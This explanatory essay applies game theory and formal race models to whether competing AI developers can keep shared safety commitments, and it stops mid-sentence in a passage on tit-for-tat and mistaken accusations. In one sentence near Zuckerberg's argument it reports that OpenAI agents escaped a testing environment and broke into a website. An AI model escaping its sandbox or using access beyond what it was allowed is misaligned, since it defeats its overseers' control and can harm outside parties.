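# Can rival AI developers rely on one another to keep shared safety commitments?

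## What is a shared safety commitment, and what does it mean for interests to be partly aligned?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and investment, but they would all lose if an AI system caused a disaster. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. Yet any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to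 unilaterally slow".

### What developers promise one another

A shared safety commitment is a promise by two or more developers to do or refrain from something for the sake of safety, made on the understanding that the others will do the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses nearly the same condition to define cooperation between AI companies. A company can also make a safety promise by itself. Amodei, for example, wrote that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that promise holds whether or not other companies follow. His proposal to limit the rate of AI progress, however, needs coordination across the industry.

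Shared safety commitments usually consist of fairly concrete promises. Developers may promise to test a model before release and to delay the release if the tests go badly. They may agree on a danger threshold, a level of measured ability at which they pause until better safeguards exist. They may also promise to secure their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Poor security at one company is a problem for the others too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a competitor can close a large gap just by stealing the leader's weights.

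Developers may also limit the pace of development, such as by capping the compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models) that goes into the next system. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes another version from Amodei's essay, a "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves. The article ranks this among the hardest things to get governments to accept. Finally, developers may agree to report incidents, which Amodei's plan makes part of the outside evaluators' job.

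All of this takes time or money. Askell and colleagues count the extra testing and research, the lucrative products a careful company declines to build, and the possible loss of a first-mover advantage, which is whatever a company gains by reaching the market before its rivals. They are cautious about the last item because companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some industries they do better than the pioneer. If being first is worth little in AI, companies give up little by keeping a safety commitment, and the rest of the problem is smaller too.

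### Breach, exit and trust

A breach is breaking a commitment while still claiming to keep it, as when a company announces that its new model passed the agreed tests but its staff skipped half of them. An exit is openly leaving a commitment, or rewriting it so that it no longer binds. If a company announces that it will no longer delay releases, its rivals can adjust their own plans immediately. After a breach, the rivals keep holding back and falling behind for as long as the breach stays hidden.

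It can be unclear whether a company has kept or broken a commitment. Askell and colleagues note that a vague agreement may leave the parties with no definite point at which to respond, and that a company may fall short unintentionally because it failed to foresee the effects of its low spending on safety.

Trust here means relying on another party without checking its conduct each time or threatening a penalty. A developer can also rely on a rival because it has worked out that the rival gains more by keeping the commitment than by breaking it. This kind of reliance depends on the rival's incentives at the time. Askell and colleagues use "trust" more broadly, for one company's confidence that another will cooperate, whatever the basis. This broader sense is called "confidence" below. They add that confidence and incentives strengthen each other. If a rival gains more from cooperating, it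 is more likely to cooperate, which makes it safer for the developer to cooperate too.

### The payoff table

Interests are partly aligned when the parties rank some outcomes in the same order and others in the opposite order. The table shows an example in which two developers, A and B, have made a shared safety commitment. Each decides once whether to keep it, without knowing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

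| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. Both developers prefer the outcome where both keep the commitment (3 each) to the one where both break it (1 each). They disagree about the other two outcomes, since A's best outcome, breaking alone for 5, is B's worst. Neither would have a reason to break the commitment if they ranked every outcome alike, and they would have nothing to agree on if their rankings were exactly opposite.

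If B keeps the commitment, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking it whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both break it, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The cell where both break the commitment is the only equilibrium, meaning the only cell where neither party can do better by changing just its own choice. This argument holds for a single decision, but repeated play can change it.

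This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. A developer must do best when it alone breaks the commitment, second best when both keep it, third best when both break it, and worst when it alone keeps it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress the same point about their own table, where two nations get 3 each if neither races to build AI as capable as people and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These figures differ from 5, 3, 1 and 0, but they are in the same order and so lead to the same conclusion.

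This order of payoffs does not always hold, and without it there may be no dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each in a round, while two who both develop safely get only 1 each. Each player also does better by being unsafe, so the game is a Deadlock, in which a promise to be safe would not be worth making. The risk of ruin restores the shared interest in safety. Over the whole race, two safe players can each expect 59, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Mutual safety is therefore better once the chance of ruin passes about 13 per cent. Partial alignment thus depends on the rivals seeing some danger in the race.

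### Adding a disaster that hits both

The first table doesn't account for a disaster that spreads from one developer to the other. Suppose each developer suffers an expected loss of *d* from such a disaster if at least one of them breaks the commitment. Both developers' payoffs then fall by *d* in every cell except the one where both keep the commitment.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | −*d*, 5 − *d* |
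| **A breaks** | 5 − *d*, −*d* | 1 − *d*, 1 − *d* |

If B keeps the commitment, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 − *d* by breaking it, so keeping is better when *d* is greater than 2. If B breaks it, A gets −*d* by keeping and 1 − *d* by breaking. Breaking is then better by 1 however large *d* is, because A bears the disaster cost either way.

So the game remains a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is below 2. When *d* is above 2, each party does best to keep the commitment if the other keeps it and to break it if the other breaks it. This is called an assurance game, a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both keep the commitment and one where both break it, and both parties prefer the first.

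Published models of AI races find the same switch from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have two countries choose once between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. When the perceived costs of the technology exceed the advantage of getting it first, cooperation becomes more stable, though both countries may still accelerate. In the table above, the threshold is 2 because the advantage of breaking alone is 5 − 3. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the assurance game from the premises of people who favour racing. They argue that if superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would risk great-power war and loss of control of the system, so states that care most about survival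 should prefer joint restraint.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely doom must be for joint restraint to be an equilibrium. It assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds the dangerous system, and that a side that builds it alone either wins a prize or brings doom on everyone. The chance of doom multiplied by how bad doom is must then outweigh the chance of winning multiplied by how good winning is. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of doom. At ninety-nine times as bad, it is 1 per cent. A commenter objected that someone running such a project might expect fast AI progress to save them from ageing and death, and so value the prize far more than outsiders would expect.

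The objection is a good one because *d* and the prize are estimates made by a few decision-makers, and rivals need not share them. Suppose A puts *d* at 4 and B puts it at 1. By B's estimate, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it will break the commitment. A would have kept the commitment with a partner who shared its estimate, but once it knows that B will break, it does better to break too, so the less worried party determines the outcome for both. Askell and colleagues describe this effect, in which an incautious company that underrates the risk gives cautious companies reason to expect that nobody will return their restraint.

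The value of *d* is also likely to be smaller than the harm a disaster would do, because it counts only the developer's own losses. Askell and colleagues observe that much of the damage from an AI failure would fall on people who are neither the company nor its customers, and that a company cannot pay out more than it has. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a disaster that costs each of two firms only its future profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society.

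### What each game requires

In an assurance game, the parties need confidence in one another's conduct. To work out how much, Askell and colleagues weight each payoff by the probability *p* that the other party cooperates. With the payoffs above, keeping the commitment is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(*d* − 1). At *d* = 3, a developer must think it more likely than not that its rival will keep the commitment. At *d* = 5, just over 25 per cent confidence is enough, and at *d* = 11, just over 10 per cent. Anything that lets developers see what the others are doing helps, and the LessWrong post concludes that verification is the hard part of a treaty in such a game and that enforcement is, strictly speaking, unnecessary.

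In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence in the rival does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will keep the commitment still gains 2 by breaking it. The parties also need a penalty that falls only on whoever breaks the commitment. With *d* = 0, a penalty of 2.5 lowers the lone breaker's payoff from 5 to 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by keeping the commitment. If the rival also breaks, the penalty lowers the developer's payoff from 1 to −1.5, less than the 0 it would get by keeping. Keeping is then better whatever the rival does. A shared disaster loss of 2.5 would have reversed only the first of those comparisons. Askell and colleagues conclude that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of those that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

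Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument shows how much a small change in the payoffs can matter. They lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But these changes put the payoffs exactly on the boundary, like those in the table above at *d* = 2. Against a rival that holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3, and against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. A nation with those payoffs never does worse by racing. Their case depends more on a further claim, that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

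Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that a shared disaster restrains anyone once a race has begun. Tan assumes that each player expects the rival to accelerate and that the winner takes nearly everything. Because the disaster would harm both players equally, that harm cancels when a player compares deploying with waiting, just as *d* cancels in the column where B breaks. Making the disaster worse therefore does not stop the race, and in Tan's model it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. One of Tan's remedies is making developers liable for deploying unsafely, which is a penalty in the sense just described.

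Fudenberg and Koh also study a race in progress, but they reach a more hopeful result because their firms can change speed at any moment and respond to one another. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a fixed rate. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low. Both are equilibria at middling risk, as in an assurance game, and only pacing is at high risk. A firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster, a possibility that Tan's assumptions and the one-off table both exclude.

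Developers disagree about how large *d* is, and the strongest arguments for a high value concern disasters that nobody has yet seen. Later sections therefore use the payoff table with *d* = 0, the case where a shared safety commitment is hardest to keep.

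## How strongly does competition push a developer to break a safety commitment?

In the payoff table, a developer gains an illustrative 2 by being the only one to break the commitment. Formal models of AI races instead derive the gain from how much speed a developer gets by cutting safety work, how much the winner takes, and how likely a disaster is. The models below describe what developers would do without a commitment, and so how strong a temptation a commitment would have to withstand.

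### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

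A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams have all promised complete safety, none of them knows how capable any team is, and one team considers lowering its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and a fraction ε of those wins now ends in disaster. The team therefore gains by breaking its promise when *e*/*μ* is greater than 1/*n*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, both teams end up at a safety level of one half, with a 50 per cent risk of disaster. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent. If enmity (*e*) falls to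 0.5, two teams keep to complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
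| Every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level whether it is strong or weak. Once it knows it is weak, it has little to lose by cutting precautions, since it would probably not have won anyway. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it, which leaves almost no safety if the two are nearly level. Public capabilities are usually more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, but they are safer when enmity (*e*) is low and capability matters little (low *μ*). With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, 67 per cent if all capabilities are public, and 50 per cent if no team knows any.

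This complicates shared safety commitments, because an inspector who checks whether a rival is keeping its promise may also learn how far along that rival is. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to respond to a breach. In models where teams can respond, knowing more about rivals has better effects.

### Rounds, a final prize and the chance of losing everything

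Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the race over many rounds. In each round two developers choose between SAFE and UNSAFE and divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. SAFE costs *c* and moves at speed 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. Two SAFE developers therefore get *b*/2 − *c* each, and two UNSAFE ones get *b*/2 each. If they choose differently, the SAFE developer gets *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* and the UNSAFE one gets *sb*/(*s* + 1). With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer earns the following per round:

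| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays SAFE** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Plays UNSAFE** | 2.4 | 2 |

On these payoffs alone, the game is a Deadlock, because a developer does better by choosing UNSAFE whatever its rival chooses, and two UNSAFE developers do better than two SAFE ones.

The final prize and the risk of disaster change a developer's incentives. The first developer to finish wins a prize *B*, and developers that tie split it. A SAFE developer needs *W* rounds to finish, while an UNSAFE one needs only *W*/*s*. But a developer that is UNSAFE throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

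Take a short race, with *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100. Two SAFE developers average 51 per round, 50 of which comes from the prize. A lone UNSAFE developer averages 152.4 if it escapes disaster, and two UNSAFE ones average 77 each. Multiplying the last two figures by the chance of escape gives a different game at each level of risk:

| Chance of disaster | Both SAFE | SAFE alone | UNSAFE alone | Both UNSAFE | Game |
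|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 80% | 51 | 0.6 | 30.5 | 15.4 | Assurance game |

The game is a Deadlock up to a risk of about 34 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 67 per cent, and an assurance game above that. In an assurance game, both developers can still settle on being UNSAFE. In Han and colleagues' simulation of developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, safe conduct spreads only when the risk exceeds about 78 per cent. Above the same threshold, a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be SAFE or UNSAFE does better by being SAFE.

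In a race for a large prize, these limits depend almost entirely on *s*, the factor by which cutting corners multiplies a developer's speed. Developers are better off if all of them are safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe conduct spreads only when it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If UNSAFE tripled a developer's speed, the two limits would be 67 and 89 per cent. Developers in the range between them, which the paper calls the dilemma zone, would all be better off safe but become unsafe anyway. The zone grows with the number of developers, because a single UNSAFE developer can take the prize from all the others.

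A long race puts less pressure on safety. Over a million rounds, the same prize adds only about 0.01 per round, so market earnings decide the outcome. Safe conduct then spreads when the risk is above about 64 per cent. If unsafe work also has a 10 per cent chance in each round of being discovered and earning nothing, that threshold drops to about 56 per cent. In the short race, the same chance of discovery makes almost no difference because discovery doesn't affect the prize. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, later added rewards and punishments that act on speed itself (see the next section).

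The limits look alarmingly high because a developer in this model loses only its own earnings in a disaster. Han and colleagues found the same short-race results when the racers shared the loss, but their calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. They also leave out this harm when they suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in some races. A 30 per cent chance of disaster counts as acceptable in those races because the developers earn more on average.

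### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates timings and probabilities for a race between three AI labs. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research, which means training stronger models. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A slower lab gains more safety knowledge before it reaches each level of capability, but it also runs dangerous models for more months.

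In Gan's model of a race between three labs, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. Finishing a year earlier than a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5. Gan compares this race with a common rule that gives every lab the same research share, set at the level that is best for the three together.

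| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must lower cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 per cent, which just offsets the loss from receiving the industry's value a month later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much.

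A racing lab that waits a month loses the same 0.25 per cent, plus another 2.5 per cent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. It also counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin three labs, so the month must bring three times as much safety for the lab to find waiting worthwhile. This raises the threshold from 2.75 per cent to about 8.3 per cent. Gan divides that total into 0.25 for the ordinary loss from delay, 0.50 for the risk that each lab imposes on the others, and 7.5 for the contest over the prize.

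The same figures measure the temptation to break a commitment. At the pace set by the common rule, one more month of delay brings a benefit of 0.25 per cent, far less than a racing lab would accept in return for waiting. Each lab would therefore gain by speeding up again, and Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to stay at the common pace.

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, which is that labs do not count all the hazard their own research adds. If the prize first stops rewarding speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the risk under the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two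 orders is 65 per cent. The contest does far more damage when labs can leave most of the hazard to their rivals, because the two causes multiply each other.

A single careful lab achieves little in this race. If one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, which achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three. If one lab makes a milder cut, to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if every lab did the same. When the prize is small compared with what the labs keep anyway, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

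Spending more on safety leaves most of the risk in a race. If every lab must give safety 25 per cent of its compute, the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also keep to a common pace, it is 4 per cent. By Gan's formulas, five times the compute makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. The labs also respond to the lower danger by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, which shortens the time for safety research to about 16 months. The common pace allows almost four times as long as the race does. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

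### How much of Gan's result comes from its assumptions

The 18 months are an input to the model. Gan takes them and the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and describes them as a scenario rather than estimates. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets the contest's sensitivity to speed so that they choose exactly that share. The 7.5 per cent for the contest is therefore what remains of the assumed speed after accounting for the other two causes. The model calculates the 69 months, but nobody has observed a race of this kind to check them against.

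The results change considerably under other assumptions. With two labs instead of three, the race lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 per cent. With four labs, it lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81 per cent. If a full-speed race carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. But a racing lab then requires only about seven times as much safety per month as the rule does, and competition explains 44 per cent of the gap on average, so the risk that falls on others becomes the larger cause.

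Gan looks for a sensitivity to speed at which labs settle at 50 per cent capability research, but the model has no such value when the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent. That risk limit is close to the median risks of 5 to 10 per cent that AI researchers give in surveys Gan cites, although those surveys do not ask about a full-speed race in particular. With a 9- or 12-month period and the original sensitivity, labs put all the compute they can into capability research. At low risk, what labs lose by waiting and the hazard left to others are enough to push them past 50 per cent.

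The 69-month figure depends most on the assumption that safety research makes AI steadily safer over time. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual 5 per cent cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Without this progress, delay would only prolong exposure to the hazard, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

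### Firms that can answer one another

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, whereas Gan's labs choose theirs only once. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and the safety threshold advances at a speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk until the leading firm passes the threshold. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

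In this model, the two firms' profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) if both race than if both pace themselves to the safety threshold. When the hazard of racing is below that figure, both firms do better by racing, and joint pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. When the hazard is above this second figure, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium. The risk depends only on the firm in front, so a leader at the safety threshold can remove it by slowing down for a while, and the safety it gains is worth more than the part of its lead that it loses.

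With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.0. If safety advances at 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm then gives up little growth by waiting. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, whereas in Gan's model more productive safety research led the labs to race harder.

Between the limits, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.9, measured against their starting profit, two evenly matched firms get 0.400 each if both pace and 0.345 each if both race. But neither firm can reach the better outcome alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, against 0.345 if it races from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it makes racing the better choice when the rival races.

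A developer is more likely to gain from a breach when its rival can't see its capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that secretly races during that delay builds a lead that lasts even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the secret racer's payoff under their formula is 0.345 if the rival responds at once and 0.417 if it never finds out. The payoff from keeping the pace is 0.400, so as the delay grows, a breach goes from a 14 per cent loss to a 4 per cent gain. Racing and pacing have equal payoffs at a delay of about 0.6 of the model's time units, which do not correspond to any number of months. If the payoff from pacing were below 0.345, pacing would fail however short the delay, and if it were above 0.417, pacing could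 survive any delay.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint possible, because firms can punish a breach once they see it. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Developers watch and respond to one another over months and years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation. Armstrong and colleagues' model still describes the final stage of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

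### Does self-interest already favour a safe pace?

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports his argument that users will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, that companies face liability for harm, and that trust will increasingly decide which models succeed. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes him as writing that labs have a "strong natural incentive" to align their models (make them do what people want) and that any lab that neglects this "will fall behind". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar case for market pressure.

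In some models, developers can have reason to stay safe despite competition. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep to a safe pace without any agreement when the risk is very high. In the long race in Han and colleagues' model, UNSAFE earns less per round than SAFE against a safe rival if customers catch and reject unsafe work in more than 58 per cent of rounds, even before counting disasters. In the short race, though, a developer that is caught every time can still win the prize, and UNSAFE is the better choice against a safe rival until the risk of disaster reaches about 66 per cent.

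Zuckerberg's best reply would be that an untrustworthy developer would lose the prize too. In Gan's terms, this means the prize would depend less on speed. If a head start counted for half as much, racing labs would take 29 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. If it counted for nothing, the risk would be 12 per cent. The case for relying on self-interest therefore depends on whether customers choose the most trustworthy AI or the most capable one. The 1,386 employees who described intense pressure not to slow down evidently think speed still matters a great deal.

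Liability addresses the other cause, the risk a developer imposes on others. Even if each lab in Gan's model fully accounted for the damage its speed does to its rivals' prospects, the risk would still be 33 per cent. Liability to the public could lower it further, but only to the extent that a company can pay for the harm it causes.

Customers also judge only what they can see. They have reason to avoid an agent that disobeys them, but may like one that faithfully helps them do harm. Choosing a different model also can't prevent dangers that arise before there is a product. For example, according to the Hindustan Times article, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into a website.

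Zuckerberg's own example is Meta's Muse model, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same. The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes give up time for safety on its own. However, Meta delayed a release, which a company can do while still developing its next model at full speed.

His other proposal does address the pace of development. Mathur quotes him as saying that Meta has committed to putting most of its compute into products that serve people rather than into "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other labs could do the same. In Gan's model, the racing labs already give 45 per cent of their compute to customers. If all three raised that to 50 per cent and took the difference out of capability research, the period would lengthen from 18 months to less than 19.

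## When does reciprocity keep rivals to a commitment without trust?

The labs in Gan's model choose their speed only once, but real developers release one model after another and can change course each time. This makes reciprocity possible, where each developer keeps a commitment as long as the others do and responds to a breach by breaking it too. Developers that do not trust one another may then keep their commitments because a breach would lose them more in later rounds than it gains them now.

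### How later rounds change the payoffs

Suppose A and B play the game in the payoff table repeatedly. Both keep the commitment until one breaks it, and from then on both break it. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. How well it works depends on the discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the next round's payoff matters relative to this round's.

A developer that gets 3 in every round has a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks the commitment gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good when

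3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Ending all cooperation is the harshest response the table allows, so if δ is below 0.5, reciprocity alone cannot get both developers to keep the commitment in every round.

Above 0.5, the repeated game is an assurance game. At δ = 0.75, the totals over all rounds are as follows:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always breaks |
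|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always breaks** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each developer does best to reciprocate if the other does, and to break the commitment if the other always breaks it. A should reciprocate if it thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance that B will. At δ = 0.6 that chance must be at least 50 per cent, and at δ = 0.9 only about 6 per cent. But two developers that expect the worst of each other can go on breaking the commitment however high δ is.

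### Why an expected decisive lead weakens the threat

Between AI developers, δ depends on how much a company values later income and how likely another round is. There is no further round to protect once one developer gains a decisive lead, because the leader has nothing to fear from its rivals and the others have no cooperation left to lose. If a developer values the next round's payoff at 95 per cent of this round's and sees an 80 per cent chance that the race will still be open by then, its δ is 0.76. If it comes to see a 50 per cent chance that someone will gain a decisive lead first, its δ drops to about 0.48, and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it from breaking the commitment.

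δ also depends on the length of a round, which is the time a developer can spend breaking the commitment before its rivals respond. That depends on how quickly they detect the breach. If the race has a 5 per cent chance of being decided each month, δ is at most 0.86 when rivals respond within three months, 0.54 when they take a year, and below 0.5 when they take 14 months.

A known end date is worse still, because nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both developers break the commitment in it. Since they will do so whatever happens in the round before, they have no reason to keep the commitment in that round either, and the same reasoning, known as the last-round problem, applies to every earlier round. Askell and colleagues make the related point that very rapid progress would make AI development resemble a one-off game. An uncertain end does not undo cooperation in this way as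 long as another round remains likely enough. A commitment would therefore be in more danger if every developer expected the race to end on the same date than if they expected it to last equally long but did not know when it would end.

### What people do in repeated games

Economists test these predictions by having people play a prisoner's dilemma for money and letting a random draw decide after each round whether the game goes on. The chance of another round serves as δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 such studies with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Most participants played many games, each with a new partner.

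Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate how δ and the payoffs affect the share of people who cooperate in the first round. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formulas give these shares:

| δ | In a person's first game | In a person's fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 75% |

In laboratory games, players hardly respond at first to δ, the weight that future rounds carry, but they respond strongly once they have experience. This is a problem for AI developers, who will probably have only one race and no practice games. They can study the incentives more carefully than a student in a laboratory can, but they may still misjudge how their rivals see those incentives.

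Cooperation is also far from certain when δ is high enough to support it. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it was not. At a δ of 0.875, the share was 86 per cent in a game where a player gained little by defecting alone and lost little by cooperating alone, but only about a third in two games with harsher payoffs. The calculation that gave 0.5 leaves out the loss from cooperating alone because it assumes the other side will reciprocate. People who are unsure of their partner evidently take this loss into account.

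The last-round problem also appears in experiments, though less abruptly than in theory. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length. According to the survey, people cooperated more when the end was random, even though both kinds of game were equally long on average. In games of fixed length, many people cooperate at first, but almost nobody does in the last round.

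Most of this cooperation seems to come from self-interest. The survey describes work by Dreber and colleagues, who found that players' generosity in a separate game did not predict whether they would cooperate when cooperation was an equilibrium. When asked about their motives, most players said their main one was to earn the most points in the long run. Reciprocity can therefore work between people who have no particular goodwill towards each other, as long as they expect to meet again.

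### Tit-for-tat and mistaken accusations

Under grim trigger, cooperation never resumes after a breach. A developer that plays tit-for-tat keeps the commitment in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this strategy famous with the computer tournaments he held around 1980.

Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, so it requires more patience. A developer that breaks the commitment once and then returns to it gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so tit-for-tat deters this breach only if δ is at least two thirds.

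The bigger weakness of tit-for-tat is how it handles mistakes. Suppose both developers keep the commitment in round 2, but B wrongly concludes that A has broken it. Each then copies what it believes the other did:

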